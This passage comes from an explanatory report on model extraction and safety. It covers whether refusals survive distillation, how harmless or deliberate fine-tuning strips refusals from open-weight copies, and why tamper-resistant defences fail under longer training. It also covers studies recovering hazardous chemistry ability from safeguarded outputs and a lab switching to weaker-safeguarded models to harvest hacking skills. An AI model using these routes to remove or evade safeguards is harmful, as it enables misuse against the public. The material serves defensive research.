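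### Copying compared with ordinary fine-tuning

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, made the kind of comparison missing from the medical study, but with general instructions instead of medical questions. They started with three small models that already had refusal training. They trained one version of each only on reference answers to harmless instructions. They trained another on the same answers and also to match the next-word probabilities of a larger model from the same family. The table shows how often each version complied with harmful requests on two tests, under the training arrangement that generally reduced safety more.

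| Starting model | Test | Before training | Reference answers only | With the larger model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 3 billion weights | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| LLaMA, 3 billion weights | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion weights | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma, 2 billion weights | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen, 3 billion weights | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
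| Qwen, 3 billion weights | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning damaged Qwen's safety about as much as learning from the larger model did. The same is true of Gemma on SORRY-Bench, where compliance more than tripled with both methods. LLaMA's safety declined considerably more on HarmBench when it learned from the larger model, so distillation can sometimes do extra harm. Some of the copy's decline in the medical experiment therefore likely came from fine-tuning itself, but we can't tell from these results how much.

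The copy gives harmful answers whatever caused the loss of refusals, but the cause matters for the claim about extraction. If any fine-tuning on harmless data has the same effect, a person who wants a less guarded model can fine-tune an open-weight one without querying a commercial model at all.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The rule that a copy learns only what the harvested responses show has a possible exception. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a second model on the numbers alone, and it sometimes shows a preference for cats too. As its title indicates, the paper attributes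 the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged.

If a model can pass on a liking for cats through numbers, perhaps it can also pass on a habit of refusing through answers about programming. But Cloud and colleagues found that both models had to share a starting model. Someone copying Claude or GPT has no access to the model that its developer started from, so on present evidence, refusals should not pass to the copy this way in most cases of extraction. They still could if someone copied a service built on an open-weight model and used the same model as their starting point.

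Even when the original and the copy share a starting model, the published evidence is more about copies losing refusals than inheriting them. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) used the same model as both the original and the copy's starting model, and trained each copy on answers to harmless questions. When the original was intact, the copies stayed nearly as safe as it was. On 100 harmful requests, the Llama copy gave 2 unsafe answers and its original gave 1, while the Qwen copy gave 6 and its original gave 4. Because these copies began with all of the original's refusals, the result shows that they kept them through training but doesn't show that a copy can learn refusals from the answers.

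The researchers then suppressed the original's refusals by increasing amounts and trained new copies on its answers to the same harmless questions. At the strongest setting, the Qwen original gave unsafe answers to 92% of harmful requests and its copy to 60%. The share of the damage that passed to the copy was

(60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 61%

For Llama it was 32%, though 19% of the original's outputs were garbled at that setting. At milder settings, the Llama copy stayed safe even when its original gave unsafe answers to 45% of requests. König and colleagues did not run the reverse test, which would use an original that refuses reliably to train a copy that starts out refusing little. That test would show whether a copier could acquire refusals by accident.

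In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested this more closely. They trained originals to refuse whenever a prompt contained certain trigger words, then trained copies on material that did not show this behaviour. With the most effective trigger, the originals refused 99% to 100% of the time. Copies trained only on the originals' text refused at most 3% of the time, even when the copy and the original had started as the same model. Copies that also learned from the probabilities behind each word refused up to 85.5% of the time.

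Other properties of the original could pass to the copy through its text. Some originals had been trained on questions from the science test GPQA, and copies trained on their answers to unrelated instructions gained nearly 5 percentage points on that test, on average. Mansurov and colleagues attribute the difference from triggered refusals to how widely each property affects the original's output. Training on test questions slightly changes the model's word choices in many places, while a triggered refusal changes the output only when the trigger appears.

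Like a behaviour tied to a few trigger words, refusal shows mainly when a prompt calls for it, and a copier usually gets the model's text without the full set of probabilities behind it. But a developer's refusal training covers thousands of situations, so it could leave a broader trace than a few trigger words do. *Imprinting* (2026) found that training on correct answers to ordinary reasoning and knowledge questions could shift how a model decided between an operational goal and human welfare, and that the direction of the shift depended on which model had written the answers. A general leaning towards caution might therefore pass to a copy more easily than a rule about what to refuse.

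Distillation can also make a model refuse harmless questions more often. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled reasoning models refused 32% of harmless moral questions, against 0.5% for ordinary instruction-trained models. They also leaked less private information. But they rarely declined questions about events after their training data ended, which they had no sound basis for answering. A single refusal rate would not show these differences between types of question.

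### Anthropic's statement

In February 2026, Anthropic said copies were "unlikely" to retain its safeguards. By September, it said more firmly that the safeguards "do not transfer" when an unauthorised laboratory distils its models. Just before this sentence, the September report refers to Anthropic's own research on distillation, but to support a claim about dangerous abilities. The report gives no refusal rates for Claude, or for a copy before or after it was trained on Claude's outputs.

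The statement is plainly true of filters, monitoring and bans, because they were never part of the model. For refusals, the best published support is indirect. R1's censorship is nearly absent from its distilled models, and triggered refusals failed to pass through text. The medical experiment is consistent with the statement but is weak evidence. The statement is also plausible because the copiers focused on coding, reasoning and software tools, where Claude seldom has reason to refuse.

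Some of the collected data probably did contain refusals, however, because Moonshot and DeepSeek kept some of Claude's replies to their own customers. If Claude refused any of those customers' requests, the refusals would be in the data unless the laboratory removed them. A laboratory can also choose which kinds of caution to keep. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from such topics.

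The February wording therefore fits the evidence better. "Do not transfer" is too strong as a general rule, because it took so few examples to pass on R1's censorship. It also doesn't cover the refusals a copy already has from its starting model. Those can survive the training, as they did for König and colleagues, or weaken. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a model distilled from R1 did worse than its starting model on every safety test. Someone who wants a copy to refuse reliably has to train it to do so and then check that it does, but extraction requires neither step.

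## How further fine-tuning removes refusals

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, and a little training changes the model's refusals much more easily than its knowledge. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, but it also applies to copies, because whoever makes a copy has its weights.

### A thin layer over what the model knows

Refusal training does not remove the dangerous knowledge a model picked up in pretraining. According to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), safety training makes a model less likely to use its ability to produce harmful content but does not eliminate that ability.

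Much of this suppression happens in the first few words of an answer, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. When they sent harmful requests to Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of the model without refusal training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they made its answers start with a refusal phrase, that fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. This version had already learned from ordinary text that someone who starts by declining usually goes on declining, so refusal training only had to teach it the opening.

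A little arithmetic shows why this is enough to make a model look safe. Write x for a request, h₁ for the first word of a harmful answer and h₂ for the rest of it. Then

P(harmful answer | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂ | x, h₁)

Suppose that before refusal training, a model has a 0.5 probability of producing the first word of a harmful answer and a 0.8 probability of finishing the answer once it has started, which gives an overall probability of 0.4. If training cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the overall probability drops to 0.0008, but the model will still finish four out of five answers that get past the first word. Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. Refusal training had changed the probabilities of the first few words a great deal and those of later words very little, and once an answer had a compliant opening, the chance of harmful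 content rose from near zero to more than half.

They attributed this to the way developers train models. People who write example answers don't write ones that start helping with a crime and then stop. When a model learns from scores on its own answers, it soon begins nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, so it rarely produces the harmful text that the training would need to penalise.

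Later work largely confirmed this account. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) found that the training signal is strong for early words and fades for later ones, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the same effect mathematically. But developers can avoid this effect. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), reordering the training examples almost tripled the suppression of unsafe words well into the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before committing to a response, which moves the decision away from the opening words.

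A model has usually detected that a request is harmful before it writes the first words of its answer, where a refusal appears. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal signs of this detection grow clearer as a harmful answer goes on. Fine-tuning can therefore leave the detection intact but break its connection to the refusal.

### Losing refusals by accident

According to Qi and colleagues, research in 2023 had already shown that fine-tuning a model on a few harmful examples could undo its refusals, and that even fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken them.

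The largest recent study of accidental weakening of refusals is by Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using only harmless data. They counted refusals as weakened if a version complied with at least 10 percentage points more harmful requests than the original model, and 84 of the 138 met that standard. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and with 34% to 59% after the lighter runs that weakened its refusals.

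The kind of data made a large difference. The table covers the seven models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only weights added to the model. It counts each run separately.

| Harmless training data | Runs | Runs that weakened refusals |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions and answers | 42 | 39 |
| Programming instructions and answers | 21 | 15 |
| Mathematics problems and medical exam questions | 42 | 3 |

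Programming was one of the copiers' main targets in the campaigns against Claude, so training on the collected answers could well weaken the starting model's refusals unintentionally. The mathematics result offers limited reassurance because those runs were short. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) trained a Llama 3 model on mathematics problems for 7,000 steps (adjustments of the weights), 35 times as long, and its share of harmful answers on one test rose from 10.5% to 22.9%. The two studies used different tests, but a copier training on millions of exchanges is closer to the longer run.

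Chance also affects how often a fine-tuned model refuses. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with the same model and data, changing only the random starting conditions, the rate of harmful compliance differed by up to 26 percentage points. Nobody can therefore infer from the harvested data alone how often a particular copy will refuse.

Cao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had erased the models' ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They used *probes*, simple formulas that classify a request from a model's internal activity. They fitted the probes on each model before fine-tuning and applied them unchanged afterwards. At the end of the request, the probes still classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly in every fine-tuned model, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. Just before the answer began, they missed a median of 39% of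 harmful requests in the models with weakened refusals. At that point, the probes' separation of harmful from harmless requests had shrunk more in models whose compliance had risen more. However, a probe shows what information is present, not whether the model uses it.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reached a similar conclusion by examining the weights and then transferring internal activity between models. They found that the final layers control whether recognising harm leads to a refusal. After a small amount of harmless fine-tuning, refusals became 11.2 times as sensitive to small changes in part of the last layer, while answers to science questions became only 1.2 times as sensitive. Models that had refused almost all harmful requests then gave unsafe answers to as many as 85.7% of them, but their accuracy on the science questions fell by only about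 10%.

Guo and colleagues also found that a few safety examples restored the refusals, and that forcing answers to open with a refusal-like phrase halved the unsafe answers without changing any weights. They took both results as signs that the model could still recognize harmful requests, though the probes are more convincing evidence of this. The second result is weak evidence because Qi and colleagues got the same effect from a model that never had refusal training.

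*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations for accidental loss, including that safety depends on a small share of the weights and that a model tends to revert towards what it learned in its much longer first training. These are compatible with the broken-route explanation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that although researchers have located the parts responsible for refusals in particular models, this does not show that safety as a whole is just an added filter.

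### Removing refusals on purpose

A *stripped copy* is one whose refusals have been removed by further fine-tuning. Someone can make one deliberately by training the model to comply, which takes very little training and is common. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards.

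In *RefusalGuard* (2026), harmful fine-tuning steadily weakened the internal signals that normally lead to a refusal, and ordinary forgetting could not fully explain the change. This is consistent with how safety training is lost by accident, but someone removing refusals deliberately chooses the training for that effect and can continue until satisfied.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of how well this works, covering 21 open-weight models, five with special defences, and nine kinds of tampering, some harmless in intent. Hossain and colleagues searched for the version of each attack that most damaged safety, then scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. They counted an attack only if the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than a tenth. Every model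 still scored above 0.74 for harmful answers under its most damaging attack.

Removing refusals therefore doesn't always take away much of a model's ability, although it can. Without the limit, one model's accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. That model looked very harmful when judged by its willingness to answer, but it had lost much of what would make its answers useful. A limit of a tenth still allows some loss, and two small models became noticeably more harmful when the limit rose to a fifth. The loss is probably modest for a copier with ordinary skill, and nothing in these results suggests that dangerous ability disappears along with the refusals.

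Most of the models had no more than 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. In preliminary tests, Hossain and colleagues found models with 32 and 70 billion weights about as easy to tamper with as smaller models from the same families. The best copies may be far larger still. Fine-tuning them would take more hardware, but anyone who could train such a copy already has it.

The evidence for the second half of the second premise, that the holder can cheaply remove a copy's refusals, is thus much stronger than the evidence for the first half, that copying loses them. The second half would be false only if somebody found a safeguard that survives further training.

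### Preserving refusals during fine-tuning

Some methods protect a model's refusals while a well-meaning person fine-tunes it. Qi and colleagues based one on their account of the role of a response's first few words. It penalises large changes in the probabilities of the first five words but lets training change later words fairly freely. They tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat and one of Google's Gemma models.

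After ordinary fine-tuning on a summarising task, the Llama model gave harmful answers to 23.4% of harmful requests. With the penalty, it did so for 3.2%, and its summary score was only slightly lower, at 50.1 instead of 51.7. Accuracy on mathematics dropped more, from 41.7% to 37.4%. Even when the model was trained on harmful examples, the penalty cut the share of harmful answers from 88.9% to 4.6%. But whoever runs the training has to apply the penalty, so it can help a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers but can't stop someone who has the weights and wants to remove the refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) also cites a later attack that gets past defences that protect only the first words of an answer.

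Qi and colleagues' other method extends refusal training beyond the start of an answer. They trained the Llama model on answers that begin harmfully and then break off into a refusal. After a harmful opening, the original model continued harmfully in 42% to 57% of cases, and the retrained one in 3% to 5%. The retrained model also lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data. Deliberately harmful fine-tuning still undid its safety training, though often less completely.

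A simpler approach is to mix safety examples into the new training data. The developer's original examples would be best, but developers rarely publish them. Fang and colleagues had each model write its own substitutes, filtered them, and rewrote the unsafe answers as refusals. These examples made up one tenth of the training data. The table shows the average share of harmful answers after fine-tuning on five harmless tasks.

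| Model | No safety examples | First public safety set | Second public safety set | Model's own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.95% | 2.53% | 14.01% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 | 6.28% | 3.62% | 31.60% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41% | 11.78% | 42.21% | 10.70% |
| Mistral | 45.54% | 12.81% | 43.42% | 13.68% |

The models' own examples helped in every case. One of the public sets made three of the four models much worse, so adding data described as safety data doesn't always help. Only OLMo 2's developer released the original safety data, and those examples did about as well as the model's own, at 0.60%.

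Fang and colleagues describe the loss in the new skill as minimal, which is mostly right for three of the models but not for Mistral, whose accuracy fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on a language test and from 56.9% to 52.7% on medical questions. Mistral and Qwen2.5 still gave harmful answers more than a tenth of the time.

Guo and colleagues tested two gentler training methods, LoRA and one that favours weights where small changes have less effect. Both reduced the early collapse of refusals, but the protection weakened as the training data grew. These methods are therefore poorly suited to extraction, where the copier aims to collect as much data as possible.

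### Safeguards meant to resist tampering

A developer who releases a model's weights cannot control later training, so any protection must be built into them before release. Researchers have proposed dozens of such safeguards, and one of the best known is TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). TAR simulates short attacks on the model during training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives them. The paper presented TAR as the first method to hold up in the paper's tests.

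That robustness depended on the tests used. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) report in *A Few Steps Further* that the original conclusions about TAR and a similar defence, RepNoise, did not hold in a later evaluation that made fairly ordinary changes, such as using a different random seed or different data. Casper and colleagues found the same problem across the field. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers test them, the best last only several hundred steps. Standard refusal training fails within dozens of steps.

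Zloczower and colleagues examined the designs of fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning to find out why they fail. Some aim to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and others aim to make it lose its general ability if someone tries to teach it such behaviour. Every design assumes that the attacker will change the weights by only a limited amount or train for only a short time, but a real attacker decides how long to train after seeing the finished model.

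They tested six of the defences on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights by continuing the same attack for up to 3,375 steps. In all 72 runs with a defended model, the model was more harmful afterwards than it was at release. On Llama-3.1, under the most intense of three training settings, the defended models' final harmfulness scores were between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. Results varied more on the other models, as these runs at the same setting show (both scores run from 0 to 1).

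| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

VAA on Zephyr is the one clear success, but the defence lowered the model's general ability score by more than a third, from 0.664, before any attack. The result also doesn't show that VAA would withstand a longer attack. "More harmful than at release" is an easy threshold to meet, and the smallest rise in harmfulness was only 0.022, but the average was 0.372. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once and left out one of the four families of design they had identified.

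Hossain and colleagues found the same trade-off with TAR. It lowered the worst harmfulness score of a Llama 3 model by 0.12, but the score was still high. Before any attack, the model with TAR scored 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% without it. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. None of the seven defences they built themselves withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's ability. One of them did cut a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a much weaker attack, which used little training and few harmful examples. Such defences may therefore still be worth having against careless users.

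There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from safeguards that work by slowing the training down. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, start from a standard bound on the number of steps k that training needs:

k ≥ (L · d)² / ε²

Here d is the distance between the model's current weights and the weights the training aims for, ε is how close the training must get to them, and L measures how sharply the loss curves. Doubling L quadruples the bound. Rosati and colleagues devised a way to raise L without changing the model's answers, which makes ordinary fine-tuning very slow. But they also proved that an attacker who understands the method can undo the slowdown with work that grows only in proportion to the model's size. The proof covers a broad class of such methods, so a lasting safeguard would have to do something other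 than slow the training.

One comparison of earlier defences tested knowledge of hazardous biology rather than refusals. In most settings, the model regained the knowledge in fewer than 130 steps of fine-tuning, and sometimes in about 20. Leaving dangerous material out of the initial training has held up best. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), it resisted more fine-tuning than earlier work had tried. But even a defence that lasts thousands of steps may not deter many people. Casper and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning for that long can take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and say it is unclear whether models can be made resistant enough to create a meaningful barrier.

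### What is different about a copy

A copy behaves like any other open-weight model under fine-tuning. The copier doesn't have to defeat a tamper-resistant safeguard in the original's weights, because the copy's weights come from the starting model. Rosati and colleagues' analysis excludes attackers with the resources to distil the model. A safeguard in the starting model would carry over, but most of these defences try to block training on harmful material, and a set of programming answers collected from the original contains hardly any.

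The larger difference is in incentives. The developer of an ordinary open-weight model has some reason to protect it against strangers. A copier who keeps the copy private has no such reason, and a safeguard would only restrict the copier's own use of the model. A copier who intends misuse would not install one, and a commercial laboratory that did would weaken a product it built to compete on ability.

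If the copier publishes the weights, it might want to protect the copy's refusals from later users, to avoid blame for what they do or to satisfy regulators at home. Low-effort methods would help prevent accidental loss. If the copy's starting model refuses reliably, the copier could mix that model's own safety examples into the data it collects by querying, as Fang and colleagues did, and a business that later fine-tunes the copy could do the same. The copier could install only the kind of safeguard against deliberate removal that has so far failed under longer training.

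Developers who are entitled to release their models also seldom test rigorously what those models can do without safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers do such testing. A year later, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release to see how dangerous it could become.

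## What dangerous help a copy can give

A copy stripped of its refusals will answer a dangerous request, but the answer may be wrong. Fine-tuning away refusals makes a model comply without adding to its knowledge. Much of the research on copies measures only compliance. In Jahan and Sun's medical experiment, for example, LLaMA Guard labelled answers unsafe, but nobody checked whether the advice would have worked.

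Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model without safeguards would answer 60 of 100 dangerous requests correctly. Its safeguards let only two answers through, so users receive about one correct answer. A copy with its safety training removed answers all 100. If it has only its starting model's knowledge, perhaps 5 of its answers are correct, and a user without expertise can't tell which. If training on the original's answers closed 40% of the gap between 5 and 60, the copy would get 27 right. The danger of a copy therefore depends largely on how much that training adds in the fields where the original's safeguards are strictest.

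The original model's safeguards withhold dangerous answers, so a copy trained only on the permitted ones has never seen the answers it would need to imitate. At first sight, the copy should therefore give no dangerous help that the original doesn't.

### Dangerous ability from harmless answers

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, tested how much dangerous help a copy can give with hazardous chemistry. Four of the six authors worked at Anthropic. They fine-tuned open-weight models on harmless answers from a Claude model, then scored them on tasks that Anthropic had designed its safeguards to block. The open-weight models refused nothing before fine-tuning, so any gain had to come from greater ability.

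The measure *performance gap recovered* is the share of the gap closed, which is the copy's gain over its starting model divided by the original's lead over the same starting model.

The original's score must come from an unrestricted version, because a model that refuses every task would score close to zero. With invented scores of 2.0 for the starting model, 3.0 for the copy and 4.5 for the original, the result is (3.0 − 2.0) / (4.5 − 2.0) = 40%.

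The real figure was close to that. Llama 3.3 70B, the starting model in most of the experiments, recovered 38.8% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A Llama model with 8 billion weights recovered 24.7%, the least of the four models tested.

Two comparisons suggest that Claude's answers caused the improvement. When Kaunismaa and colleagues instead trained the open models on the models' own answers, or on chemistry textbooks, the models improved little or got worse. The textbooks only went up to undergraduate level, so they poorly represent what a determined person could find.

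The copies also learned more than Claude's writing style, unlike Gudibande and colleagues' copies of ChatGPT. Harmless answers from more distant scientific subjects had much the same length and layout, but training on them recovered as little as 7% of the gap. Part of the answer to the puzzle is that safeguards sort requests by the harm an answer could do, while much of the knowledge behind a harmful answer is also found in harmless ones. A copy can learn that shared knowledge from permitted answers and combine it with what its starting model already knew.

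The amount recovered also depended on which model was copied and what that model was allowed to answer. All the results below are for Llama 3.3 70B, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as the upper end of the gap.

| Original | Answers used for training | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | harmless, first set | 38.8% |
| Claude 4 Opus | harmless, first set | 71.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | harmless, second set | 33.7% |
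| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | harmful | 50.9% |

Safeguards that withheld harmful answers reduced the gain by about a third, from 50.9% to 33.7%, but switching to a stronger original model made a larger difference. On one of the eight tasks, the copy trained on Claude 4 Opus's answers did considerably better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself. With more training data, scores on some tasks kept rising up to 10,000 examples, while others levelled off after 500.

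The 71.1% is the share of the gap up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the copy recovered, so it does not show how close the copy came to Claude 4 Opus. In the invented example, if a newer original scores 6.0 and a copy trained on its answers scores 3.8, the copy has recovered (3.8 − 2.0) / (4.5 − 2.0) = 72% of the gap to the older original, but only (3.8 − 2.0) / (6.0 − 2.0) = 45% of the gap to the newer one. The experiment shows that stronger originals produce more dangerous copies, but not that copies are catching up with the originals.

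Copies trained on harmless answers from an experimental system with unusually strict filters recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for copies trained on answers from an unfiltered version of Claude. The filters blocked 99.92% of the harmless chemistry questions that the researchers tried first, but let through enough other harmless material to produce a similar gain.

Anthropic reported in September 2026, citing its own research, that distilling a frontier model can help a copy gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the harvested data contains little on those subjects. That is hard to reconcile with the chemistry study by Kaunismaa and colleagues, in which the gain fell quickly as the training data moved away from the tested field. Reasoning traces may explain the difference, since they may teach general problem-solving that plain answers do not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet,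 the original model in most of the chemistry experiments, predates Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic published no scores, so the chemistry study remains the better guide, at least for harvests of plain answers.

### What the grades measure

All these percentages depend on a grader's judgement of written answers. An older method counted the expected technical terms in each answer. Kaunismaa and colleagues had a language model compare each answer with reference answers, part by part, and score it from 0 to 8, where 4 meant equal quality.

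To check both methods, they asked experts on chemical weapons to choose the better answer in each of 120 pairs, which covered half of the tasks. The newer method agreed with the experts 88% of the time and the older one 75%. Always choosing the longer answer would have agreed with them 72% of the time, so the older method, which counts terms, was barely better than measuring length. The choice of method matters because Llama 3.3 70B recovered 61.5% of the gap by the older method but 38.8% by the newer one.

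When the researchers planted realistic mistakes in good answers, even the newer method lowered the score in only 50.9% of cases, against 10.5% for the older method. The 88% agreement is on which of two answers is better, and one answer can be clearly better than the other even when both are useless.

Kaunismaa and colleagues also compared models' answers on harmless chemistry with published procedures that specialists had vetted. The published procedures scored 4.6, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.6 and Llama 0.8, which suggests that Claude, the model being copied, was itself well short of expert work. A copy that closed 40% of the gap between Llama and Claude would score about 1.5. If the hazardous tasks follow the same pattern, which the study does not establish, such a copy's answers would still be far from working.

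Nobody carried out the copies' instructions, so the study doesn't measure how often they would succeed. Someone acting on them would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, and would have to avoid being caught. Even one wrong detail in the instructions can make them fail. If a plan has ten essential steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan is correct about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 95% per step, the figure is about 60%. A modest rise in an average score can therefore accompany a large rise in fully correct plans, or no useful change if most plans still contain a fatal error.

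Hacking tests are stronger evidence in this respect because they measure whether a model can break into a practice system. But they leave out much of a real attack, such as defenders who notice failed attempts.

### Keeping knowledge out of the model

A refusal leaves the original model's knowledge intact, and some of it reaches the copy through other answers. Developers can instead leave the knowledge out of the training data or try to remove it after training (*unlearning*). Unlearning usually fails the same way refusal training does, because a little fine-tuning brings the ability back.

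Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that distillation can make the removal of an ability last. They used harmless abilities as stand-ins for dangerous ones. In one experiment, they trained a small model on English and Korean, and an otherwise identical one on English alone. They then trained a copy of the bilingual model and a new model with random weights to give the same outputs as the English-only model.

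A model can behave as if it lacks an ability and still have most of what it needs to regain it. Lee and colleagues trained two models to imitate an English-only model. One had previously learned both English and Korean, and the other started from random weights. Both came to match the English-only model almost perfectly, in Korean as well as English. But when they were then trained on Korean text for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model recovered the language quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did. Models that had learned all four operations of arithmetic showed the same pattern after imitating one that had learned only addition and subtraction.

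The result also held when ordinary unlearning replaced the perfectly ignorant model. Lee and colleagues used three existing methods to suppress Korean in the bilingual model, then distilled each result into a model with random weights. The new models resisted relearning much better than the suppressed ones, in some cases nearly as well as a model that had never been trained on Korean. One method worked less well for arithmetic, where it had removed the unwanted ability less cleanly before distillation.

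This lowers the risk from extraction only if the copier trains a model from scratch. Copiers usually fine-tune an existing open-weight model, so the copy starts in the same position as the bilingual one. If the starting model learned dangerous material in its first training, imitating an original that lacks this knowledge will not erase it, and brief further training can bring it back.

Lee and colleagues also tested a compromise that damages the old weights without discarding them:

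new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise

α sets how much of the old model is lost, and β sets the strength of the noise. Lee and colleagues then repaired the damaged model by distilling the suppressed one into it. A larger α made the removal last longer but required more computing. At its strongest, the method was as robust as training from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing. On a more realistic test of hazardous knowledge, using a Google model with 2 billion weights, the method still slowed relearning but lowered a general-knowledge score by almost 5%. Rival methods offered a similar trade-off. The team suspects it used too little data to repair that model. A copier has no reason to do any of this, so the method is useful mainly to developers who release open-weight models that others will build on.

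Those developers can also filter the data before training begins. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, filtering out text related to dangerous biology left general ability unaffected, and the models resisted relearning the material through fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text. They could still use dangerous information included in the prompt. A copy built on such a model would start with less dangerous knowledge to bring out. Kaunismaa and colleagues used ordinary starting models without this filtering, so it is not known whether training on harmless but closely related answers collected from another model would supply the missing knowledge.

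Filtering training data may be less effective against hacking. Suppose a new model scores 90% on a hacking test, up from its predecessor's 30%, and removing cyberattack material from its training lowers that score to 80%. The removal cancels a sixth of the improvement, and the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one.

A result like this is plausible because hacking depends less than biology on knowing specific facts. Someone who has never read about a particular pathogen cannot work out its properties by reasoning alone, whereas finding a flaw in a program depends much more on understanding programs. No developer will remove that understanding from a model it sells to programmers. Programming is also the ability copiers most want from Claude, so hacking is the most likely way for a copy to become dangerous when the outputs collected to train it contain nothing harmful.

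### Zhipu and GLM-5.3

In the best-documented hacking case, the copier deliberately sought hacking skills. Anthropic reported that Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, ran a campaign to collect the hacking skills of leading American models before releasing its own GLM-5.3. Zhipu first tried Claude Fable, the model with Anthropic's strictest public safeguards against hacking, but gave up because the safeguards degraded what it collected. Its staff then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and the top model of another American company, which Anthropic does not name, because they judged the safeguards on both weaker. The other company's model supplied solutions to hacking exercises, and Opus 4.6 mostly graded them.

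Anthropic has an interest in showing that its newest safeguards work, but the account is not entirely favorable to the company, since one of the easier targets was another Anthropic model. Strong safeguards protected one model, and the copier switched to others. How much this weakened the resulting copy depends on how much worse the next-best original was, and nobody has published a comparison.

GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The comparison may overstate GLM-5.3's lead, because the public version of Fable 5 passes many hacking requests to a weaker model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis by Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 can build a complete, working attack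 on a software flaw without human help. Anthropic had restricted its own Claude Mythos Preview in April because of the same ability.

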